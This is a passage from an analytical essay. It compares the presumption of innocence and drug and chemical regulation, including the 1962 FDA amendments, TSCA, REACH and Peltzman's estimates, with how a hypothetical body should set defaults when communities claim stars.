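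The majority in a survey may be wrong about how bad an error is. But if the deciding body is a vote of everyone alive, or a panel drawn from the public, its members will probably not start out weighing the errors as Blackstone did. Telling them to do so may not help. In a later experiment that the Wilson Center for Science and Justice describes, people read about a burglary trial, and in one version the defence lawyer reminded the jury of Blackstone's maxim. The reminder did not change the votes of people who were already inclined to convict. A body could likewise write a strong presumption of inclusion into its constitution and still apply a weak one.

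### What happens once everyone adjusts

Epps mainly objects that defenders of the Blackstone principle look only at single cases. A rule that makes conviction harder also changes what criminals, legislators and voters do. Legislators may make up for the lower chance of conviction by lengthening sentences, which wrongly convicted people must also serve. The rule may also lead to more crime, and so to more trials. Suppose it cuts the share of innocent people among those convicted from 4 to 3 per cent, but convictions rise from 10,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of innocent people convicted each year would then rise from 400 to 420.

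Bronsteen and Masur (2015), in *The Overlooked Benefits of the Blackstone Principle*, reply that these effects could just as easily favour the principle. Longer sentences might deter offenders and keep them in prison, so crime need not rise. They also cite happiness research which finds that people adapt to prison, so the tenth year is much less bad than the first. The lasting damage to health, work and family, however, is almost as great after one year as after ten.

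If three innocent people in every hundred serve twenty years each under the Blackstone principle, and six would serve ten years each without it, the total is sixty years either way. But if most of the harm comes from going to prison at all, the system without the principle is much worse for the innocent.

Johnson, in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, also doubts that the principle harms defendants, and argues that it helps innocent ones by promoting equality. In *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* (2016), Epps concedes that his critics have shown his account of the principle's drawbacks to be one-sided. He no longer argues that the principle hurts innocent people on balance. But he still maintains that even if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a rule strongly favouring acquittal would not necessarily do less harm overall.

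Epps is right about this, and the example of 1,000 claimants is limited for the same reason, because it fixed the number of abhorrent claimants at 50 whichever default the body chose. An easy test might attract more of them. The body might also protect itself by making every share smaller or by stationing inspectors around every star, and harmless communities would then be worse off under a rule meant to help them.

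How much claimants would lose depends on what they want. A community that wants only to live quietly around one star loses little if the body cuts its share from ten stars to one, but loses nearly everything if the body refuses it any share. For such a community, as for Bronsteen and Masur's prisoners, avoiding the worst outcome matters much more than differences of degree. A classical utilitarian who thinks ten stars full of happy people are ten times as good as one would value a one-in-ten chance of ten stars as much as one star for certain.

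A common explanation for why voters tolerate harsh treatment of defendants is that they cannot imagine facing trial themselves. Epps therefore suggests that the system might become more lenient if powerful people were more exposed to punishment. The deciding body could likewise make its members submit their own values to any test they set for others.

### Does the standard free too many guilty people?

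Laudan thinks that proof beyond reasonable doubt is much too demanding a standard. Dei Vecchi reconstructs Laudan's argument in *Laudan’s Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*. The argument concerns about 45,000 American trials for violent crime in 2008. Some 15,000 ended in acquittal, and Laudan estimates that at least 75 per cent of those defendants, or about 11,250 people, were guilty.

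Laudan first suggests that prosecutors seldom take weak cases to trial. He then cites Scotland, where juries could return a verdict of "not proven" as well as "guilty" or "not guilty". In the mid-2000s, 71 per cent of people acquitted of homicide there received a "not proven" verdict, and Laudan assumes that the jurors thought them probably guilty. He also cites an American study from the 1960s in which judges described only 5 per cent of cases as clear acquittals. In 45,000 trials, that would be 2,250 cases, or 15 per cent of the acquittals. Laudan treats most of the other 85 per cent as cases in which the defendant was probably guilty.

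Dei Vecchi first replies that Laudan contradicts himself. Laudan has long argued that "beyond reasonable doubt" is not a real standard of proof, because judges leave jurors to rely on how confident they feel and no set amount of evidence counts as enough. If the standard requires no definite amount of proof, Laudan cannot also show that it requires too much.

The second, more damaging reply is that almost all of Laudan's evidence consists of what prosecutors, judges and jurors believed, and he himself insists that such people can feel sure without good evidence. Scottish jurors might have chosen "not proven" whenever they were not certain of innocence, even if they thought guilt unlikely. Laudan also does not explain why Scottish verdicts, or American judges' opinions from the 1960s, should apply to American trials in 2008. Dei Vecchi does not claim to know the number of wrongful acquittals.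 It may be as high as Laudan thinks, but Laudan has not shown that it is.

The arithmetic also counts everyone who was probably guilty as guilty. If 11,250 of the acquitted each had a 60 per cent probability of being guilty, we should expect only 6,750 of them to be guilty. Even if all 11,250 were, the comparison with Blackstone's ratio would depend on how many of the 30,000 people convicted were innocent. Laudan reports that he knows of no study that puts the rate of false convictions above 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, 1,500 of those convicted would be innocent, which gives 7.5 wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. At 2 per cent, 600 would be innocent, which gives almost 19. DeKay showed, moreover, that no ratio of errors can by itself prove that a threshold is wrong.

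Laudan also has a moral argument that does not depend on Blackstone. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* proposes comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with their risk of becoming the victim of someone falsely acquitted. By Laudan's own figures, as Dei Vecchi reports them, a false conviction is less than twice as bad as a false acquittal. A factor of two would imply a standard of proof of about 67 per cent.

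His comparison is attractive partly because the same citizen runs both risks and can ask which system would be safer to live under. With value systems, the risks often fall on different people. The founders of the community risk being wrongly excluded, while the children they would raise around the star could be harmed if the community is wrongly included. The deciding body must then weigh one group's interests against another's.

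### The state's power and the shame of conviction

Lawyers often defend the presumption by arguing that the two sides are unequal. A defendant may have one overworked lawyer, while the state has police, laboratories and the power to compel witnesses. Epps quotes the legal scholar Laura Appleman, who stresses that the parties to a criminal case are the accused and the state, and that the accused can lose liberty, privacy and sometimes life. Epps replies that severe penalties do not by themselves justify favouring acquittal, because a state could instead punish more people more leniently.

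The inequality is at least as great for a community of 40,000 facing a body that governs a galaxy. That is a good reason to make the body pay for the investigation, but a weaker reason to make it lose whenever the evidence is unclear, because the community's members know their own intentions far better than any inspector does. A prosecutor can often establish who fired a gun without the defendant's help, but nobody can find out how a community means to bring up its grandchildren without learning a great deal from the community.

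Conviction also marks a person as a wrongdoer, whereas quarantine confines people without blaming them. In a passage that Garrett and Mitchell quote, the US Supreme Court lists reputation, along with liberty and life, among the things a defendant stands to lose.

Refusing a community a share may also condemn it, and more severely if the default is inclusion. A body that presumes inclusion refuses only communities whose values have been shown to be abhorrent, so every refusal amounts to a public finding of evil. If the body presumes exclusion, a refusal may mean only that the evidence was unclear. Similarly, Epps describes how people who leave prison suffer more where the public believes that courts rarely punish the innocent. A presumption of inclusion would therefore harm fewer reputations, but each more severely. The term j in the cost ratio formula, which represents the separate wrong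 of refusing someone harmless, would then be larger under a presumption of inclusion.

### Proving a negative

Innocent people may have no way to prove that they did nothing. Someone who spent the evening at home alone has no witness, and a court that required one would convict many innocent people because they had been alone. The prosecution, by contrast, has to prove that a particular event took place, and events usually leave evidence.

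A claimant under a presumption of exclusion has an even harder task. A defendant with an alibi needs to account for only one evening, but the community would have to show that neither its members nor their descendants will ever do serious harm. Thirty peaceful years on Earth would be some evidence of that, though far from proof. If the deciding body required proof of harmlessness beyond reasonable doubt, it would refuse almost everyone.

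But the objectors would also struggle to prove their case. Volokh notes that Hale, who favoured letting five guilty people escape, admitted that many witches would go free because good direct evidence of witchcraft was hard to find. Real offences such as poisoning pose the same problem when the offender leaves few traces. A community that plans to start torturing people only after it arrives has left none. If neither side can prove its case, the side that bears the burden of proof loses nearly every time, so the difficulty of proving a negative shows only that the choice of default is important. The body could lower the standard of proof, or ask the claimant for proof of something it can show, such as that it lets members leave.

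### Who is asking for a change?

Most of these reasons concern the harm courts may do to innocent people. Picinali (2020), in *The presumption of innocence*, thinks this is the wrong foundation. On his "deflationary" account, the presumption is only a rule about who has the burden of proof. He bases it on a principle of inertia in argumentation: roughly, that things stay as they are until someone gives a good enough reason to change them. The prosecution wants to change the defendant's position, so it must make the case.

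The principle of inertia is simple enough to apply almost anywhere. The community does not have the star and is asking for it, so it seems to be the party that wants a change. By that reasoning, inertia supports a presumption of exclusion.

The answer changes, however, if we choose a different starting point. If the community already lives around the star and the deciding body wants to evict it, the body must justify the change. If everyone alive begins with an equal claim to the stars, refusing one group departs from equality. And a political philosopher who presumes in favour of liberty will say that anyone who stops people from settling an empty system must justify doing so. In a criminal court, everybody agrees on the starting point, because the defendant has not been convicted. People who disagree about the future often disagree about the starting point too, so applying the principle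 will mostly lead them back to the view of ownership they already held.

Even with an agreed starting point, inertia would settle only the burden of proof, because Picinali leaves the standard out of the presumption.

Laudan's view that the presumption concerns what the prosecution has proved, not what jurors believe, is also modest. He argues that people cannot come to believe something about a stranger just because a judge asks them to, but anyone can accept that they have not yet seen proof of guilt. The verdict also does not depend on a belief in innocence, since jurors who strongly suspect the defendant must still acquit if the proof falls short. And American judges tell jurors to keep presuming innocence until the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. That makes sense as an instruction about what has been proved so far, but it would be absurd advice about belief, because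 confidence in someone's innocence should fall gradually as evidence of guilt accumulates.

*Putting the ‘presumption’ back in the ‘presumption of innocence’* also separates presuming from believing, but draws on Ullmann-Margalit to argue that the rule is a genuine presumption.

On Laudan's reading, a deciding body can honestly presume inclusion without believing that strangers are good. Its members need only say that nobody has yet shown the community's values to be abhorrent. They could presume exclusion just as honestly, by saying that nobody has yet shown those values to be benign. His account therefore gives no reason to prefer either default.

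The deciding body could borrow one instruction from the presumption of innocence, whichever default it chose. Laudan thinks that jurors should disregard the fact that officials suspected the defendant enough to hold a trial. This deprives them of useful information, since roughly 80 per cent of people who go to trial are convicted and most defendants are guilty. The deciding body could likewise ignore the mere fact that someone has complained about the community, and consider only what the complainant can show. It would lose less information than a jury does, because communities put themselves forward, whereas police and prosecutors select defendants on suspicion.

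### When the law itself may be wrong

A high standard of proof protects people from mistakes about whether they broke the law, but not from mistakes in the law itself. During the Salem witch trials of 1692, the Puritan minister Increase Mather wrote that it would be better for ten suspected witches to escape than for one innocent person to be condemned. If the courts had followed this advice, they would have convicted fewer people, but everyone they convicted would still have suffered unjustly, because nobody can harm a neighbour by magic.

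Tomlin (2013), in *Extending the golden thread?*, builds an argument on this gap. If courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because it is so important not to punish people who should not be punished, then lawmakers should be just as careful about what they make a crime. A bad law leads to such punishment as surely as a mistaken verdict does. A man imprisoned for a love affair with another man, in a country that forbids it, may be guilty beyond any doubt and still suffer an injustice. Most legislatures create crimes by a simple majority, and Tomlin suggests that they might require a supermajority instead.

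Of the arguments about the presumption of innocence, this one comes closest to the deciding body's problem. A jury decides only what the defendant did, because the legislature has already decided which acts are wrong. The deciding body must judge both what the community will do and whether that would be abhorrent.

Suppose the body deciding whether to admit a community is 95 per cent sure the community will arrange its children's marriages, and 60 per cent sure that doing so would cause enough harm to be abhorrent. If the two doubts are independent, the probability that the community is abhorrent on this ground is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57 per cent. If the body had to be 95 per cent sure before refusing, it would refuse the community when it considered only the factual doubt, but admit it when it also counted the moral doubt, because 57 per cent is well below the threshold.

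Moral mistakes also affect more communities than factual ones. If a witness lies about one community, the body may wrongly exclude it, but if the body is wrong about arranged marriage, it will wrongly exclude every community that practises it. Better inspectors will only help it find more of these communities.

One could resist Tomlin by rejecting his premise that the danger of punishing the innocent explains the presumption. If Picinali is right that inertia explains it instead, that danger gives lawmakers no reason to copy the courts. Tomlin could reply that lawmakers should want to avoid unjust punishment anyway. The legal philosopher Richard Lippke, whom Roberts quotes, raises another objection. He wants to confine the presumption to trials because trials are the only place where we can say clearly what it means and what follows when someone rebuts it. Moral doubt illustrates the difficulty,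 since a witness can clear up whether the defendant was at the scene but not whether arranged marriage is abhorrent.

A supermajority is also a poor substitute for a standard of proof, because it measures agreement, not certainty. Two-thirds of a legislature may share a prejudice. And the rule protects only one side. Legislatures took a very long time to make rape within marriage a crime, and a supermajority requirement would have made that reform harder. If a body of 100 members needed a two-thirds vote to refuse a claimant, 34 members who approved of slavery could secure a star for slaveholders.

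These objections weaken the case for supermajorities more than they weaken Tomlin's main point. Even without a special voting rule, the deciding body can account for moral doubt when it estimates how likely a claimant is to be abhorrent. That will help claimants with unusual ways of life more than those accused of torture, since hardly anyone doubts that torture is wrong.

### Past acts and new power

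Roberts warns that it is risky to apply the presumption of innocence outside the law. One difference is that a trial concerns a past act, so evidence may exist that settles whether the defendant committed it. Courts can therefore demand near-certainty and still convict people. The community that wants a star has not yet decided everything it will do there, and people not yet born will make most of the decisions. If objectors had to prove its future cruelty beyond reasonable doubt, they would almost never succeed. It would be unjust to imprison people for cruelty they have not committed, but refusing them a star leaves them with the lives they already have.

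An acquittal also doesn't give the defendant any new power. Defendants go home with the same abilities they had before the arrest, and the police can arrest them again if necessary. The community would gain a star's whole energy output, and the nearest police would be at least 300 light-years away. Its request is more like an application to fly an airliner, and people don't consider it insulting to require pilots to pass a test first.

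Finally, a star refused to one value system goes to someone else, whereas nobody receives the freedom that a prisoner loses, and an acquittal doesn't make anyone else less free. Because someone else gets the star, a wrongful exclusion does less harm overall. But the deciding body also has a reason to refuse, since its members or their allies may get the star, and few courts would accept a juror who stood to gain from a conviction.

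That conflict of interest is a strong argument for keeping part of what criminal courts do. The deciding body should have to pay for the investigation, disclose its findings and give reasons based on evidence rather than rumour or dislike. Courts also free defendants they think are 80 per cent likely to be guilty, largely because imprisoning an innocent person is a grave harm and because an acquitted defendant is no more dangerous than before. Neither reason does much to support giving a star to a community that is 80 per cent likely to be cruel.

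## Why must drugs and chemicals be shown safe first, and what has that cost?

Regulators of medicines and industrial chemicals follow something close to a presumption of exclusion. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Congress changed the default to this presumption for drugs in 1962 and for new chemicals in 2016. Each time, the same agency went on regulating the same industry, so the two reforms show fairly clearly what such a change does.

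The usual reason for testing first is that the people at risk cannot judge the danger themselves. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes an unregulated market for medicines in which patients leave the choice to doctors, doctors rely on what manufacturers tell them, and manufacturers gain little by advertising a hazard that nobody else can check. The children the community would raise around its star are in a similar position to the patients, with even less chance of learning of the danger beforehand.

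### From sixty days' silence to a licence

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, after an untested liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people. The Act required manufacturers to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. But according to the FDA's *1962 Drug Amendments*, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, so a drug could go on sale because the agency had run out of time. According to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, companies had filed about 13,000 applications by 1962, or roughly ten a week.

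Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies in other countries, nearly reached American pharmacies under this rule. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, judged the testing inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Seidman attributes the escape to luck and to a degree of courage that no system should count on.

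Thalidomide still reached some Americans because companies could hand out drugs for research with almost no supervision. Doctors did not have to tell patients that a drug was experimental. About 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets. Some 20,000 patients got the drug, including 624 reported as pregnant, and ten women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had deformed babies. A deciding body that allowed trial settlements without inspecting them would leave the same gap, even if its rule for permanent grants were strict.

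The 1962 amendments dealt with both problems. Companies had to file a testing plan with the FDA before giving a new drug to people, and the agency had to approve the drug before it could go on sale, so if the agency did nothing, the drug stayed off the market. Congress also required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. The law therefore changed the default, raised the standard of proof and made evidence more expensive. Seidman reports that the company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968. A small firm, like a poor community facing an inquiry, might never be able to afford to produce that much evidence.

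Officials had already found that they could not judge a drug's safety on its own. FDA Commissioner Larrick testified in 1964 that a dictionary definition of safety would have forced the agency to ban insulin, so it had also considered whether lifesaving drugs worked. Judging whether a value system is abhorrent involves the same balancing of harm and benefit. Under a presumption of exclusion, a claimant might therefore have to show what good it would do, in addition to showing that it would do little harm.

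### What the old chemicals law let through

Congress set a weaker rule for industrial chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new substance, but did not have to test it first. If the EPA took no action in that time, production could begin. The agency could order tests, but usually only after finding that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without test data.

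In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15 per cent of companies' notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data. The EPA had acted to reduce the risks of roughly 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed. Nobody can say how many of the other 28,500 were harmful, because companies submitted most of them without such data. Under a lenient default, errors can stay hidden for decades because nobody has to look for them.

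The 62,000 or so chemicals already in use when the reviews began were even less likely to be restricted. By 2005 the EPA had restricted only five of them. After ten years of work, it tried to ban most uses of asbestos. A federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), partly because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would fail.

*The Lautenberg Chemical Safety Act of 2016* (Watnick, 2019) opens with the dilemma of whether to assume that something is safe until it causes harm or unsafe until it is shown to be safe. For new chemicals, Congress chose the second approach in June 2016. A company may now start unrestricted production only if the EPA finds the substance not likely to present an unreasonable risk. If the agency lacks the information to decide, it must restrict or forbid production in the meantime. The Harvard Environmental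 & Energy Law Program (2025) counts the requirement for this finding among the reform's major changes. The Environmental Defense Fund (2016) points out that the EPA also may no longer consider costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. The EPA therefore first judges a chemical's harms without weighing its benefits, whereas drug regulators weigh the two together.

The new default slowed the agency down. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that, since the reform, the EPA had typically finished fewer than 10 per cent of its reviews within the 90-day deadline. Under the old law, a chemical could go ahead if the EPA missed the deadline, but now the company has to wait for the review to finish.

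The EPA must still show that an existing chemical is dangerous before restricting it, so it presumes exclusion for new chemicals but inclusion for old ones. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* similarly exempted some medicines already on sale from the new test of effectiveness, as long as their makers kept to the uses on the label. Such exemptions can protect worse products, since a safer substitute for an old chemical must pass a review that the old one never faced. A body deciding who may hold a star would make the same mistake if it examined every new applicant but never the powers that already held one.

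### No data, no market

The European Union (EU) splits the burden between companies and regulators. Its main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), has been in force since 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it, and must supply more data at higher volumes. Companies must gather information on their chemicals' properties and enter it in a central database (Ranger, 2026, *EU REACH regulation*). The principle of "no data, no market" covers old chemicals as well as new ones.

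However, a company can sell a substance once the European Chemicals Agency accepts that its registration file is complete, even though no official has found the substance safe. Authorities that want to restrict it must show that the risk is unacceptable. The burden moves back to companies for some especially hazardous substances, such as certain causes of cancer, after the EU puts them on a special list. A company that wants to keep using one must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

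REACH therefore treats most substances much as a presumption of inclusion would treat a community that had to open its records at its own expense. This arrangement depends on the records being complete. A 2026 paper from the Council of the EU lists better compliance of registration files among the aims of a revision of REACH that was then planned. The European Commission's scrutiny board had rejected a first draft in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced that no proposal would follow, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

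Regulators are still restricting chemicals under the existing rules. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) lists 11 restrictions since 2022 and 6 more in the final stages. That is a small number compared with the more than 20,000 registered substances, though one restriction can cover a large group of them.

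### One trial or two

The default for American drugs hasn't changed since 1962, but the standard of proof has. The FDA first took "substantial evidence" to mean two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as results from animals or similar drugs. Robert Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) reviewed all the novel drugs the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017 onwards, the most common number of studies behind an approval was one.

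In February 2026, two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally require one trial with confirmatory evidence. Makary has since left, and in July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, disowned policies that had appeared only in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. The two articles at issue concerned cell therapies and personalised medicines. In December, a Clinical Supply Leader column, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, still treated one trial as the FDA's standard.

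By convention, a trial gives a useless drug at most a 2.5 per cent, or 1 in 40, chance of appearing to work. If the drug must pass two independent trials, that chance falls to 1 in 1,600. Requiring a second trial also keeps out more effective drugs. If an effective drug has a 90 per cent chance of passing each trial, 10 per cent of effective drugs are rejected when one trial is required and 19 per cent when two are. Moving from two trials to one therefore lets through 40 times as many useless drugs and cuts wrongful rejections by nearly half, before accounting for the confirmatory evidence. Companies face a presumption of exclusion whether one trial is required or two.

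### What precaution requires

Environmental lawyers often defend such rules by appealing to the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger versions. Governments adopted a weak version at the United Nations' 1992 Earth Summit, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. It bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. A deciding body that followed it could not ignore the former members' stories of cruelty merely because they were unproven. But it could still presume inclusion, because Principle 15 does not assign the burden of proof.

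The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, calls for precaution when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. If the same rule applied to requests for a star, its effect would depend on what counts as a threat. Every claimant would have to prove that it is benign if any request counted, but most would never have to prove anything if only a credible complaint did.

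In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that the strong version defeats itself because forbidding something can be as risky as permitting it. A ban on the pesticide DDT may allow malaria to spread, and a country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. A principle that forbids every step that risks serious harm therefore forbids the regulation too, and leaves no permitted option. Sunstein suggests that people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks.

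Refusing the community its star is also risky, because a worse group may get it. Mulligan (2021) describes a similar problem with medicines in *Peltzman Revisited*. While people waited for regulators to approve COVID-19 vaccines, many turned to remedies outside the FDA's control, some of which may have been useless or unsafe.

Noah Sachs, an American professor of environmental law, defended the strong version in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He reads it as a default that the proponent can overcome by showing that the risk is acceptable, so it does not forbid all risky activities. This answers the charge of incoherence, because regulators can always follow a rule about who must prove what. But it does not settle how much proof to demand, and a regulator who demands too much will still cause the harms that Sunstein describes.

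The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006. He would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the risky option could end in disaster, and the people deciding care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. The first two conditions plausibly hold for the community's request. The third depends on who is deciding. People content with a quiet galaxy would lose little by refusing doubtful claimants, but someone who wants every star to support happy lives could lose a great deal.

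### How many good drugs did the 1962 law cost?

Sunstein's objection matters in practice only if refusals do substantial harm. In 1973 the Chicago-school economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure that harm for drugs. He estimated how the number of new drugs had responded to growing demand before 1962, then projected that relationship forward. Mulligan reports that the projection was 41 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) a year, but only 16 appeared. The American total also fell by 54 per cent relative to the British one.

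If the missing 25 drugs a year were all useless, the law had done what Congress wanted, so Peltzman checked whether doctors had been buying useless drugs before 1962. If exaggerated advertising had fooled them, demand for new drugs should have dropped as they learned from experience. Instead, demand four years after launch was about the same as at launch. New drugs also held their sales no better after 1962, when the FDA had certified that they worked. Peltzman concluded that few purchases had been wasted.

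Seidman estimates that consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and another $50 million because of weaker competition. The estimated net loss of $250 million to $350 million was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their medicines.

FDA officials replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had begun before the law. *New Drug Approval* adds that a similar decline occurred in other countries. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier trend, and his comparison with Britain suggests that the American decline had an additional cause. But thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors, who might have become more cautious even without a new law. The British comparison accounts for this only if the fright was equally strong in both countries.

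The officials also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly stable for 22 years. If so, most of the missing drugs would have added little. Peltzman answered that the agency's idea of importance was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change.

Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, raised a more damaging objection when he pointed to a drug that doctors prescribed often, even though most experts thought they should hardly use it. Steady sales show that doctors are satisfied, but Congress had demanded controlled trials because satisfied doctors can be wrong. So the estimated waste of $100 million could be much too low. Peltzman's figure for lost drugs is stronger evidence that the law reduced the supply of new medicines than that it left patients worse off.

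Peltzman admitted that he could say much less about safety. He guessed that the law had so far prevented few disasters and delayed few great advances. One more disaster like thalidomide could have changed that result, and a decade of data is very little evidence about disasters that happen once in a generation. The deciding body would have the same trouble if a few terrible claimants accounted for most of the expected harm.

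William Wardell, a pharmacologist, looked at particular drugs instead. He compared the medicines available in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971, and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained by being cautious. When Nelson challenged Peltzman to name a valuable drug that Americans lacked, Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs that Wardell had studied, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol turned out to be a bad example, because by the mid-1970s doctors in Britain had found that it could damage patients' eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

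Wardell was nonetheless right that some delays had little to do with science. Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972 because one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already, could block them all. The agency later removed some of these obstacles. That official had applied the default much more strictly than Congress required.

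Officials also have personal reasons to be strict. FDA Commissioner Schmidt complained that Congress had held countless hearings about drugs the agency approved, but none that he could find about its failure to approve one. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) describes the victims of such failures as lying in an "invisible graveyard". A patient harmed by a bad drug can appear in a newspaper, but people who die for lack of a drug that never went on sale seldom know what would have saved them.

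Unlike with drugs, wrongly excluding a value system often produces more visible victims than wrongly admitting one. A community that is refused a star knows what it has lost and can protest outside the deciding body's offices, while children suffering 300 light-years away under a value system that was admitted cannot. Officials who want to avoid protest might therefore admit too many claimants, whereas at the FDA the same motive would lead them to approve too few drugs.

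### How strict should a trial be?

Peltzman's estimate covers the whole market, but the harm from a useless drug or a missing cure varies by disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how strict a trial should be for each disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the steps in an earlier version of the same title.

They measured severity on a scale from 0 to 1. For each disease, they added the deaths it caused to the years that people lived with disability, weighted by how serious the disability was. They divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or had died of it. This gave the harm, per patient, of rejecting an effective drug. They put the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient for every disease, based on figures for the side effects of medical treatment. They also counted the harm to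 people who took a useless drug during the trial, and the harm to everyone who had to wait while a longer trial delayed an effective drug. They assumed that half of all candidate drugs work, and looked for the trial with the lowest expected harm.

The table gives some of the results from the 2015 version. The cost ratio, r, is 0.07 divided by the severity.

| Disease | Severity | r | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
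|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 0.26 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The published article puts the best limit at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual limit of 2.5 per cent is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

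Suppose companies develop 1,000 drugs for pancreatic cancer, of which 500 work. Using a conventional trial that recognises 90 per cent of effective drugs, regulators would approve about 12 useless drugs and reject 50 good ones. Using the recommended trial, which needs fewer patients, they would approve about 139 useless drugs but reject only 6 good ones. The recommended trial gives a much better result because rejecting a good drug does ten times as much harm here as approving a useless one.

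For pancreatic cancer, r is about 1/10, which gives the same threshold as Blackstone's ratio, so a regulator should approve a drug unless it is more than 91 per cent likely to be useless. For prostate cancer, that threshold is about 42 per cent. If nobody could run a trial, and each drug had an even chance of working, the regulator should therefore approve the pancreatic cancer drug and refuse the prostate cancer drug. Its default would depend on the disease, even though it knew no more about one drug than the other.

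These figures depend heavily on the assumption that half of all candidates work. If only one in ten did, the optimal chance of approving a useless drug in a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size would fall from 27.9 to about 8.5 per cent. An easier test might also lower the proportion that work, because companies would have more reason to submit drugs they doubted. A single figure of 0.07 for side effects is also too crude, because cancer drugs can be far more toxic than most. The general lesson that strictness should depend on what people lose by waiting is more reliable than any number in the table.

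### Is a value system like a drug?

The FDA can presume exclusion without shutting out every drug because companies can test drugs on volunteers. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains that a company does laboratory and animal work, gets permission to test the drug on people, and then applies to sell it. The deciding body could run a similar trial by lending the community a small moon for fifty years. But the community's leaders would know they were on trial and might behave differently because of it, whereas a pill's effects don't depend on whether anyone is measuring them. The trial would also include children born on the moon, who would not have volunteered.

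A drug company can also give identical tablets to a thousand people and compare them with a thousand others, but there is only one such community. Medical regulators have a similar problem with treatments designed for a single patient. In February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on these treatments, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes its approach as a "plausible mechanism framework". The deciding body could likewise study the community's mechanisms, such as how it teaches its children and removes bad leaders. But biologists understand how a faulty gene causes a disease much better than anyone understands how a founder's law will shape people in a thousand years.

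Making a drug's manufacturer supply the evidence is reasonable because the manufacturer holds most of the data and can run another trial to get more. The community also knows more about itself than outsiders do, but no study could show what its members' great-grandchildren will want.

Drug approval is also provisional. The FDA keeps monitoring a medicine while it is on sale, and a company can withdraw a harmful one, as practolol's maker did. Patients already injured may not recover, but withdrawing the drug protects future ones. A body making decisions about a star 300 light-years away would have much less chance to correct a mistake, so in this respect it has more reason than the FDA to be careful.

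When regulators reject a drug, its maker loses money and patients may lose a cure, but the molecule itself cannot be wronged. Refusing a harmless community does wrong its members, as the term j reflects. This is the main reason not to copy drug regulation directly. A company whose drug fails can develop another, but the community cannot apply again with different values without giving up what it wanted the star for.

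## How have states set the default for political parties and religions?

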